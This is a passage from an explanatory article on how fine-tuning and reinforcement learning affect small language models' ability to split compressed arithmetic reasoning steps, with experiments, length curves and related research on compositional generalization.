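In the five-operation problem above, two steps of two operations each lead from pens to keys, and the subtraction that gives the number of bells is left over. Every training problem had 8, 16 or 24 operations, which divide evenly into pairs, so the model had never seen a trace in this format that ended with a single-operation step.

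The models could very likely subtract 2 from 15, since both were general-purpose language models that had been trained on plenty of simple arithmetic before this fine-tuning. They had probably learned to pair operations so firmly that they no longer used a simpler step when they needed one. In that case, further training had to recover a skill that the merged traces had suppressed, which is easier than learning a new one. The researchers didn't determine whether the models lacked the skill or had only stopped using it.

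More fine-tuning on the same kind of trace would not obviously help, since it only rewards the model for pairing operations again. The researchers conclude that such fine-tuning can't split reasoning into smaller steps than the training traces contain. Adding a few traces with single steps might have been enough, but a person or another model would have to identify in advance which steps to split. That is easy with three kinds of operation but much harder in mathematics or programming, where there are too many useful operations to list.

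### Reinforcement learning on odd problems

Reinforcement learning started from versions of the two 3-billion-parameter models that had trained once on 24,000 problems, with two operations per step in the compressed formats. The new problems had 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations. The models attempted each problem eight times and received a reward only for the right answer. There was no penalty for length, and the models saw no example traces. The researchers then tested them on problems with odd numbers of operations from 25 to 103.

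Before this training, the models that had learned from merged steps did barely better than guessing on these problems. Afterwards they could solve such problems, including some much longer than any in the training set. They learned to handle the leftover operation from the right answer alone.

To learn this, a model has to produce a single-operation step by chance in at least a few attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts end with such a step and are always right, while the others are right one time in 23. Under the simplified reweighting behind the covariance formula, the share of attempts ending with a single-operation step would rise from 1% to 19%, then to 84%, then to 99%. Real training changes this share much more gradually, but the pattern would be similar, with little visible progress at first and then a rapid rise.

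Response length rose sharply when the reward began to rise, then fell as training converged. The researchers think the model first split every merged step into single operations, and later went back to merging operations in pairs, with a single operation only where one was left over.

The word counts make it plausible that the model first split every pair of steps and later wrote most steps in pairs. For a composed trace with 15 operations, splitting every pair would take about 250 words, numbers and signs, while seven pairs and one single step take 166. A model that moved from full splitting to pairs would first write much more and then less. But the published traces come from the end of training, so the fully split stage is inferred from the length curve. A model that rambled or repeated itself for a while could produce a similar curve.

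The finished traces show the last stage directly. All four compressed versions were given the same problem with 25 operations, and each used twelve steps of two operations before the last one. At that point the result was 10, and the remaining operation was to add 2:

| Model | Format in fine-tuning | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | composed | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | composed | 10 × 1 + 2 = 12 |
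| Qwen2.5-3B | implicit | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | implicit | 10 + 2 = 12 |

In the composed format, Llama added a multiplication by 1 to its solution so that even the last step had two operations. In an evolved program, the × 1 would be an intron, and an algebraic rule could delete it without changing any output. In the trace it seems to have a use, because it lets the model finish a problem with an odd number of operations in the only format it had practised. Deleting it from the text would leave the calculation correct, but a model trained on the edited trace would have to learn the one-operation step that Llama avoided.

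The labels, meanwhile, lost much of their meaning. In the training examples every quantity has its own label, but after reinforcement learning, Qwen's implicit trace uses the label ZD for 7 of its 14 quantities. The values in the trace are still right, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing in the training discouraged reusing a label.

Models fine-tuned on implicit traces needed fewer steps of reinforcement learning before the reward began to rise. The researchers attribute this to the composed format constraining the model more strongly, citing the higher entropy of composed traces. Higher entropy alone is weak evidence for this, since a model that is less certain of its next token usually tries more alternatives. The formats offer a simpler explanation. In an implicit trace, a step with one operation looks the same as a step with two, because both show only the last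 operation. To take a one-operation step, the model only has to start from the number it has already written instead of working out a hidden one. In a composed trace, it also has to write a shorter expression than any it has practised, or pad the expression as Llama did.

### Growth where the longer steps pay

As a comparison, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning on problems with 10, 12 or 14 operations. Response length stayed nearly constant throughout.

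That difference fits the covariance formula. On an odd problem, attempts that split the last step are right far more often than those that don't, so the extra text correlates with reward and training makes it more common. On an even problem, pairs already lead to the right answer, and splitting them lengthens the trace without increasing the reward. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have lengthened the reasoning because the problems required it. In SIRI's last expansion, by contrast, reasoning also lengthened on easier problems where it did little to improve accuracy.

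However, length may have stayed level on the even problems because the models presumably solved most of them from the start, so GRPO had little to learn from and changed the models little. A stricter test would use even problems that the model fails for some other reason, such as a rare operation that it handles badly. If length rose there too, the cause would be failure in general, not the need to split a step.

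The formula also doesn't explain why length fell again. Once nearly every attempt gets the last operation right, splitting the other pairs neither raises nor lowers the reward. The researchers call the final method more efficient, but that describes the result without giving a cause. One possible cause is a training term that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point, which wrote in pairs, though the term's weight was only 0.001. Another is that the models had practised pairs on thousands of problems and made fewer mistakes with them. Removing the term, or measuring the errors per operation in both kinds of step, would help decide between these explanations.

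Whatever the cause, most of the compression survived. In the 25-operation problem, 24 operations stayed in pairs, and a composed trace like this is about a third shorter than an explicit one. The researchers' summary is that reinforcement learning decomposes compressed steps. That is true of how the models learned to handle the leftover operation, but it could suggest that the models' finished traces returned to explicit reasoning much more than they did.

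### Chains, trees and larger models

The task is far simpler than most reasoning. Each operation acts on the result of the one before, so the model never has to choose between methods or abandon a failed attempt. The pairing is also unusually regular. Real compressed traces mix steps of many sizes, so fine-tuning data made from them would usually include some examples of single operations. The experiment is therefore a severe test of whether a model can split merged steps, but we can infer little from it about how often a model would need to.

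A further fine-tuning experiment gives some idea of what happens when the reasoning isn't a single forward thread. The researchers wrote the same kind of problem in three orders:

- The forward order is the one above, from pens to bells.
- The backward order starts from the question. It writes bells as keys − 2, then as 3 × maps − 2, then as 3 × hats + 10, and so on until only the number of pens is missing.
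- The hierarchical order divides the chain into pieces, finds a formula for each piece and then combines the formulas.

After training on problems with 8 and 16 operations, the models solved longer ones in the forward and backward orders, though the backward order needed more data. They failed on longer problems in the hierarchical order. The researchers suggest that this order requires the model to track several unfinished results at once. Branching solutions also require this, but the researchers didn't apply reinforcement learning to this format, so it remains unclear whether a model could learn to split merged steps in it.

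*How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* examines branching solutions with the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions form trees, like evolved programs, whereas the modular arithmetic problems contain only chains. For example, (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) is a balanced tree, while ((8 − 2) × 3) + 1 is a chain. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to more numbers and to tree shapes they had not seen in training, but they mastered shallow, balanced trees first. How easily a model learns to combine steps therefore depends on how the steps fit together.

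Whether reinforcement learning can create new combinations at all is in dispute. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models with 4 to 32 billion parameters write programs from 119 basic operations on grids of numbers. They found that fine-tuning supplied the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning maintained it but couldn't extend it to deeper combinations. The quality of the fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. A handful that allowed no shortcut was enough, while ten times as many that did allow one had no effect. (If the language has an instruction for a half turn, for instance, an example with two quarter turns doesn't force a model to combine anything.)

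An experiment on rewriting strings of symbols suggests the opposite. A small model had learned only chains of single rewrites. Reinforcement learning, again with a reward only for the final answer, first made these chains more reliable and then produced valid procedures that combined several rewrites. The trained model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts.

These two results concern building larger combinations, which requires the model to do more at each step, whereas splitting a merged step requires it to do less. Ma and Anand's finding therefore doesn't directly contradict the recovery on odd problems, but it makes it risky to assume that reinforcement learning could also repair a model whose fine-tuning had left out a necessary operation altogether. The composed traces had at least listed every operation, and the implicit ones had shown every second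 one.

Only the two models with 3 billion parameters were trained with reinforcement learning on odd problems, and only with steps of two operations. Steps of four operations could leave one, two or three operations over, and a model would have to find a way to write each remainder. A larger model might find the single step sooner, or might never lose it in fine-tuning.
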